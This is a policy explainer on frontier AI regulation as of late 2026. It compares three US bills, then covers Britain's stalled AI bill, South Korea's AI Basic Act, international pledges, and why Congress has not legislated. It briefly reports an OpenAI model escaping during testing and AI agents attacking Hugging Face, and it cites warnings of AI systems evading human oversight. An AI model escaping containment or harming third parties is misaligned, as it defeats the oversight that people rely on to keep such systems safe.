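The training delay by itself may not slow the field much, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and other developers have not stopped training. Investors did not seem to think the announcement would cost Anthropic much, since Parekh reported that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day.

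The six weeks could still be valuable if the company used them to fix a security weakness it would otherwise have left alone.

### Three bills in December

Members of Congress published stronger proposals within days of the essay. On December 2, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released a draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, according to a statement from Beyer carried by Targeted News Service. The next day, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act as part of a package that his office announced through the same news service. By then, Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act.

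All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
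| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard; government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Federal safety standards; Commerce Secretary can block a model |
| Limits on self-improvement | None directly | None directly | Agency can require limits on the pace of progress and a level of human oversight |
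| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Schiff's bill and the SAFE AI draft differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing. A license requirement keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, while a blocking power lets a developer that has met the standards go ahead unless an official steps in. With a well-staffed regulator, the results might be similar. With a small one, such as the EU's 36-person evaluation unit, licensing could delay safe models for months, and a blocking power could let a dangerous one through because nobody had time to examine it.

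Government evaluators would not need to please the companies they examine, unlike auditors whom developers choose and pay. But the government would have to recruit people who could earn far more at those companies. The SAFE AI draft also requires tests before a company uses a model internally. During internal use, a model might already be writing code for its successor, or it might escape, as an OpenAI model did in July during testing.

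**Liability.** The SAFE AI draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The draft may go further than Amodei wants, because he would tie liability to a failure to take reasonable care, and a model can act in unintended ways even when its developer has been careful.

**Self-improvement.** The draft would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also make them maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this second power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to deal directly with pacing. The proposal Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced in September would have halted advanced development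 altogether rather than regulate its speed.

The rule's effect would depend largely on who chooses the bounds. If companies specify them and CAISI cannot reject a loose one, the rule would resemble SB 53, under which developers write the frameworks that bind them. A bound on capabilities also requires an agreed way to measure them. Bounds on inputs such as computing power are easier to check, but will limit capabilities less as algorithms improve.

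**State laws.** The biggest political change is in preemption. Trahan's July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as Policy Gradients explained. Her revision leaves stronger state laws alone, as do the other two bills. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The White House had helped stop a frontier safety bill in Utah, Maloy's state, that February.

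The change lost the bill Republican support. Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner on the July bill, is not a sponsor of the revised version, though she said they were still talking. The SAFE AI draft, with one Republican backer, is now the only one of the three to have any.

### Which requests the bills meet

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to Amodei's list. It would mandate safety frameworks and testing, put evaluators inside companies, and give an agency the means to limit self-improvement and the overall pace of progress. It does not set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but CAISI could perhaps impose something similar. The other two bills would meet his request for testing and auditing but would not limit the speed of development. Schiff's bill relies on outside organizations, which is a little surprising because in September he had called independent monitors inside AI companies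 "one of the most promising suggestions" and wanted a law to require them (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

Schiff's bill matches Altman's first recommendation to the Senate in 2023, a licensing agency. It is also the kind of "prior approval" that he called disastrous in 2025. His latest position is somewhere between the two. In "People must remain in control of the future", he and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control as superintelligence approaches. The SAFE AI draft would give the government power to set such standards, including for human oversight of AI research. Trahan's bill, which has no binding federal standards, would do the least to meet this request, although OpenAI had supported parts of its July version.

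None of this will take effect soon. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The SAFE AI Act has not reached the second step of the scale, since it is still a discussion draft on which Beyer is asking for comments. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it on the first day of the new session and Trump signed it, developers would not face most of the duties until July 2028. Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents capable of taking over the internet could appear before then, between March and September 2027.

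## Britain, South Korea and international bodies

The British government took up the developers' warnings earlier than most governments. In November 2023 it persuaded others to acknowledge in writing that AI could do catastrophic harm. A new government promised in 2024 to introduce a law for the companies building the most powerful models, but has not done so. South Korea has had a law that imposes duties on such companies since January 2026, though the penalties are tiny.

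### The Bletchley declaration

In October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). He was about to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI".

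On November 1, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, which largely used the wording Sunak wanted. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, a phrase that covers both misuse and loss of control. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

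The Bletchley Declaration is not binding. Its signatories promised to cooperate and to meet again, but none of them had to pass a law, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak did not plan to. He had said the week before that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He set up an AI Safety Institute to study the models first. Leading developers agreed at the summit that governments could test their models before release, but the institute had no power to require this. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

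### The promised British law

The Labour Party won the election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, was more tentative. It said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers, and The Independent noted that it did not announce an AI bill.

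In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, the Law Gazette reported. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Soon afterwards, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were delaying the AI bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Their explanation is unproven, although the timing fits. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, also questioned ministers' motives.

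Some of the later warnings came from inside the British state. Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". In January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, quoted McCallum in a House of Lords debate and asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The next King's Speech, that May, did not mention an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

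Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet. But the frontier AI bill has still not been introduced.

### Ministers' reasons and the replies

The government maintains that existing regulators can deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office, repeated this position on September 28 when a peer asked about superintelligence. The approach works for a diagnostic tool, which a medical regulator can judge by its effect on patients, but it does little when a model causes damage before it is deployed, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. Onwurah cited that incident in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) and asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

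Narayan (2026) told another committee chair on September 23 that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was more dismissive at Labour's autumn conference, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" there. He said he therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

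John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, but no law forbids it to train a model. Even if Narayan were right about training in Britain, people there would still be exposed to models trained abroad.

Two parliamentary committees wanted legislation. The first to report was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on September 14, called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee also complained that developers were too free to pass liability on to the organizations that deploy their systems.

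The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, in cases such as the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. Ministers could give the committee the bill it wanted without addressing the catastrophic risks behind the 2024 promise. In their reply of November 20, they instead stressed the role of existing regulators. On December 1 the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) accused the government of a "continued failure" to regulate. The letter also described the reply as overdue, although ministers had replied before the group published it.

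The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came much closer to the developers' concerns. In October it questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its report of November 18, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including that the government has no statutory power to examine a model, developers do not have to report incidents, and nobody can order a developer to stop a dangerous release. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator, so a developer can release a model even if the institute thinks it is unsafe.

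### Burnham puts international principles first

Burnham gave his own warning on November 30, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He also confirmed that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department three days earlier, and said that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined.

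The developers had influenced him directly. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that weekend, and he told the committee that people in the laboratories had said "intervention is needed", according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Liam Byrne chairs the business committee, and he thought Burnham's proposals echoed its report. Burnham offered four principles:

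1. *Control.* AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. *Transparency.* Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. *Independent checks.* Outside experts verify that developers are managing the risks, perhaps while embedded in the companies, as Amodei had proposed in September.
4. *AI for good.* Developers build AI for purposes such as medicine and keep it away from bad actors.

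He wants the G20 group of the largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair. The announcement does not oblige developers to do anything, and a G20 compact would be a political agreement without legal force.

When a member asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. He gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, the government is relying on its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That should help the victims of an AI-enabled attack, but Burnham acknowledged that the bill does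 not fully deal with AI.

This order is defensible because, as the business committee noted, most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, and a strict British law might mainly delay British users' access to new models. But the EU's AI Act already binds foreign developers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain could also require incident reports now without contradicting anything the G20 might later agree.

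Timing is a bigger problem, because the G20 summit that would adopt the compact is not until November 2027. The institute warned in its letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Burnham accepted that governments might have to start applying safeguards before the summit, but he did not say which ones.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

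South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry by supporting research, data centers and start-ups. It also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and sets rules for "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, energy and hiring.

A separate article requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. They do not have to hire an outside auditor or get approval before a release. The law applies to foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in South Korea.

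South Korea's government set the compute threshold by decree at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same as California's, but added two conditions. The system must use the most advanced technology, and its risks must have a wide and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. These conditions matter because officials said that no existing model qualified when the law took effect, although the research group Epoch AI had estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about five times the threshold.

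| | South Korea | California (SB 53) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations, plus two other conditions | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| What can lead to a fine | Ignoring an official order to stop or correct a violation | Breaking the developer's own framework, or failing to publish or report | Breaking the Act's duties |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

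The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even the maximum fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, so the law's force depends mainly on the ministry's power to investigate and issue orders, and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with it. South Korea has reached the fifth step of the scale, a duty in force, but the frontier duty may not apply to any developer.

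### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, seven months before it passed the Act, South Korea co-hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit with Britain. There, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining this before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

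On paper this was stricter than SB 53, but the commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own limit.

The companies' record is mixed. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to the evaluator METR. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, and then missed its own date for the final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the model's safety testing, according to TIME. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

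The Seoul promise to stop has held up less well than the promise to publish safety plans. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. California, New York and the EU have written published or documented safety plans into law, but none has done the same for the promise to stop.

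### The statements of November 2026

France brought governments and companies together again on November 9, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate," which lets a company decide that a test is unnecessary, and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The text is not binding and has no deadlines or common limit on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

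The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had both joined the White House's SI accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make some voluntary promises, but may have preferred to make them to their own government.

Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. None of this is legally binding on either country.

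The two governments could also agree on "human control" while meaning different things by it. A general may want a person to approve each strike, while Burnham was worried about companies that let AI design its own successors. A developer could keep a human in charge of the project and still leave nearly all the research to AI. After the leaders' September summit, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. This may be more useful, because the two sides can use it without agreeing on a definition.

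António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked on November 23 for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He cannot require any country to comply, and the White House science adviser had already rejected new global governance of AI in September. A binding framework would need a treaty, and few governments ratify one within a year. Guterres's deadline falls in the same month as Burnham's G20 summit.

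## Why the warnings have seldom become law

By December 2026, twelve years after Musk's first warnings, Congress had not required any frontier developer to guard against catastrophe. Critics and politicians have offered six main explanations. Two are that developers may be exaggerating the risk for profit and that they may be lobbying against the bills their warnings inspire. The other four are fear of China, party politics, disagreement among experts, and a habit of waiting for a disaster before acting. More than one can be true, but each has to fit the fact that the European Union, South Korea, California and New York did pass laws.

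### Do lawmakers believe the warnings?

If most legislators thought the danger was imaginary, that would largely explain why the warnings have seldom become law. For *What Washington says about AGI* (2026), Zephaniah Roe had an AI model look up what every member of Congress had said publicly about AI. In January 2026, roughly 20 of the 535 members took AGI seriously, and the model found nothing substantial from 151. In November, Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026) made a similar count for the incoming Congress and found that 42 senators and 120 House members had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously.

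The two counts don't show an eightfold rise, because they used different scales and AI models did most of the grading. Amram checked nearly all the senators' grades himself but fewer of the House members'. Some of the increase is probably real. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that more lawmakers were calling for rules after the September warnings. Even so, 42 senators are well short of the 60 most bills need, and a statement commits a senator to less than a vote does.

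More congressional aides favor AI regulation than expect it. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86 percent of aides surveyed thought government should be the first to regulate AI, as did 77 percent of those working for Republicans. The figures are rough, since the published shares for older and younger aides are both above the total, which is impossible if those two groups include everyone surveyed. In April 2026, only 11 percent of senior staff thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). An earlier survey in the series, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, found that 13 percent expected AI regulation that year.

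State legislators were open to regulating AI before ChatGPT existed. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 of them in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-five percent preferred to start regulating AI right away rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to. The questions also covered AI's social and ethical risks in general, so the results don't show how many legislators feared a catastrophe.

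YouGov surveyed 108 British members of Parliament in 2023, and Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that only 23 percent felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Just 6 percent thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). British governments have still relied on those regulators since then.

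Voters are not an obstacle either. The Fulcrum reported that in a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters, majorities found many arguments against regulation convincing, but larger majorities were convinced by the arguments for it. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found support in both parties for five proposals then before Congress. Registered voters in a Fox News poll of about 1,000 ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. In September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

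However, people who favor a rule in a poll may not base their vote on it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centers helped decide important races. A member of Congress could respond to that opposition by blocking a data center without addressing the safety of AI models.

The surveys suggest that many legislators think AI needs rules and a large minority take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but few have treated that risk as urgent. Some legislators reject the warnings outright, but too few to explain on their own why the warnings have seldom become law.

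### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Cynics explain the warnings in two ways. One is that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. The other is that large developers are attempting regulatory capture by seeking rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, who formalized the theory of regulatory capture, as writing that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". The article describes AI as especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

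Yann LeCun said in 2023 that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were trying to use fear to capture AI regulation. Hassabis rejected this. David Sacks said much the same of Anthropic in October 2025, while he was still Trump's adviser, and repeated the charge after Amodei's essay on pacing. Amodei answered in 2025 that Anthropic was not trying to crush start-ups, since it had supported California's SB 53, whose main duties do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

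In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which already does much of the testing it wants the law to require of others. Karpf also doubts the independence of the evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one, and may hesitate to write a harsh report in the meantime. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

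That objection is a good reason to have government pay the evaluators. It is weaker evidence of Amodei's motives, since a sincere company would also adopt a practice before asking for a law to require it. By September, Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory and to give themselves the power to block a release, so Karpf is also wrong that he wants the industry to regulate itself.

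Several facts count against the idea that the warnings are mainly advertising. Altman and Musk were issuing warnings before OpenAI existed. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to issue his warning, and Altman put off a stock market listing because he said OpenAI had safety work to do. None of this proves that a particular warning is accurate, and a chief executive can believe in a danger while enjoying the publicity.

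The larger difficulty is that capture would explain why Congress had passed a law, but it has not passed one. If the companies were using fear to obtain rules that protected them, they failed. Researchers who study capture are at least as worried about the opposite outcome. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation with the wrong priorities. *Brainrot* (2026) gives an example of wrong priorities, arguing that the industry's influence over what counts as AI safety has led to the neglect of addiction and the loss of human skills.

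Suspicion of the companies has still weakened their warnings somewhat, and Trump used it to dismiss those made in September. But distrust can equally be a reason to regulate. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, only 8 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority, Common Dreams reported. About three-quarters or more of each party thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. The companies' self-interest therefore explains some details of their proposals but very little of Congress's inaction.

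### Lobbying and campaign money

According to this explanation, the companies mean what they say about the danger but fight the bills that would constrain them. Much in their record supports this. OpenAI lobbied to narrow the EU's AI Act and opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic got SB 1047's penalties weakened. Federal disclosure filings also show that the two companies' lobbying has grown quickly.

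| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | About $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | About $26 million |

Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement, spent about ten times as much on lobbying in 2024 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though these totals cover every subject and Meta has many interests besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent little in 2023, when Congress was first considering licensing, so their lobbying budgets do little to explain why that idea failed.

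Money has more influence when legislators have no independent experts to consult. In the 1990s, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed its own experts. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that lobbyists, companies and outside groups now provide that expertise instead. A committee drafting a rule on model testing may have to learn how testing works from the companies it wants to regulate.

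In 2026 the industry also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
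|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told senators in 2016 that industry and government should work closely on safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

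Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June, so Leading the Future's campaign against him was a clear warning to other legislators. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about two-fifths of it on his race. He lost, but his supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A state legislator considering a similar law could learn from the race that it would attract a lot of money on both sides, but could learn little about what voters want.

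After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive one was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

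White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. About $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*), so the result mostly concerns that industry. She also argues that crypto's committees had influence in Congress largely because members feared them. The same fear may have kept some members quiet about AI before November, and it should be weaker now.

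Super PACs cannot explain why Congress did nothing in 2023 and 2024, because Leading the Future only began in August 2025. The industry also loses sometimes. Several of the largest companies wanted a moratorium on state rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it. Lobbying has been much better at softening laws than at preventing them. California dropped compulsory audits and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, but both states still passed a law.

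### Fear of losing to China

A developer that must test its model may fall behind one that doesn't have to, and many members of Congress think losing to China would be worse than the risk they are asked to reduce. Of the 21 members whom Roe lists as taking AGI seriously, about a third were worried only or mainly about the race with China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if China pulled ahead, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." A federal commission on China has urged Congress to make the United States the first to reach AGI. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the White House planned much regulation.

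Fear of China does not always lead to that conclusion. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight an AI army that has escaped their control. He warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). But he said that AI from either country "should not be released until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

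China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required many companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, though the rules mainly target political content. The assessments have not kept Chinese companies from competing.

Competition with China explains why pacing had so few supporters in Washington before September 2026. It is most persuasive as an argument against a long pause or a slow licensing process. Opponents of milder rules can use it too, and it sounds weighty, but it has little force against requiring developers to publish a safety plan or report an accident. Both take up a tiny part of a frontier developer's budget and need not delay a model by a day, yet Congress has required neither.

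### Party control and the president

Republicans are much friendlier to AI than Democrats, and they have controlled Congress and the White House since January 2025. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* classified the views of 256 members based on their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of Republicans were generally positive about AI, while nearly 60 percent of Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent held the opposite view.

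The reporter, Anusha Mathur, calls her method subjective. When she asked members to check their classifications, anxious Democratic aides protested, and she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". Members who were critical of AI also did not necessarily fear a catastrophe, since many of the Democrats' complaints were about jobs, data centers and chatbots for children.

The partisan split is fairly new. In 2024, House leaders appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who agreed on 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, one of its Democrats, remembered "a real bipartisan push to do something". Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress". ABC News reported that Mike Johnson, the House speaker, has largely deferred to the White House on AI.

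Jacobson and colleagues' survey suggests that the earlier agreement was shallow. Legislators of both parties thought regulation was urgent, but 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government rules, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom wanted looser oversight. The parties could cooperate as long as nobody had to choose between a binding duty and a voluntary standard. Jacobson and colleagues saw the same pattern in Illinois. Legislators of both parties voted in 2019 to make employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, but two years later some Republicans balked at a bill requiring employers to report applicants' race.

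State laws have been the hardest subject to settle. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of congressional aides wanted a reasonable combination of federal and state rules. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), only 25 percent of senior staff, and only 11 percent of the Democrats among them, expected Congress to override state AI rules in 2026. Many Republicans and companies would accept a federal safety law only if it blocked stricter state laws, and many Democrats would reject it for that reason, so each side could block the other's bill.

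Limited time in session also made it harder for Congress to pass laws. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted only 33 working days that the House and Senate would share between July 21 and the end of the year, and found unresolved disputes within the parties as well as between them.

Party control does not explain the earlier period well. In 2023 and 2024, a president who favored AI legislation had a Senate led by his own party, but the Senate never voted on a bill to regulate frontier models. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047. Trump's opposition has not stopped the states either. Fortune (2026) reported that six months after he warned them against regulating AI, they were increasingly doing so, although with narrower bills than before. Presidential opposition is the best single explanation for Congress's record since January 2025,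 because it gave Republican leaders a reason not to hold votes even on bills that Republicans had helped to write.

### Divided experts and shifting requests

Legislators who want to follow expert advice have to decide which experts to follow, partly because experts disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 percent, but many put it far lower and others far higher. This disagreement is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because governments regulate reactors and aircraft to prevent accidents whose probability is far below 5 percent. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that AI experts broadly support regulation and safety measures.

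The experts agree much less about what a law should contain. In early 2025, RAND, a research organization, asked 24 American specialists about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. It used a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's views. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that the specialists had limited optimism about whether most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and that they became more skeptical from round to round. Since people chosen for their knowledge of AI and policy had these doubts, it is not surprising that a senator with a staff of generalists had difficulty deciding.

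Some warnings included no specific proposal for legislators to consider. The 2023 extinction statement said only that the world should treat the risk as a priority. But warnings that came with a plan hardly did better in Congress. Altman gave senators a three-point plan in 2023, and two senators based a framework on it, but no bill followed.

The developers' changes of mind did more harm to the prospects of legislation. Within two years, Altman went from recommending a licensing agency to calling prior approval disastrous. Amodei asked for compulsory tests in 2023, considered them premature in 2024, and asked for them again in 2026, though he at least gave reasons tied to the evidence. If a senator had drafted a licensing bill in 2023, Altman, the most famous advocate of licensing, would have been testifying against it by the time a committee was likely to consider the bill.

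Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) pointed out that few chief executives' policy ideas get far in Congress, which has also stalled on privacy and social media. Neither of those subjects involves judging the odds of extinction. This suggests that disagreement about AI explains less of Congress's inaction on it than it seems to, and that Congress would have struggled to regulate the industry even if the experts had all agreed.

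### Waiting for a disaster

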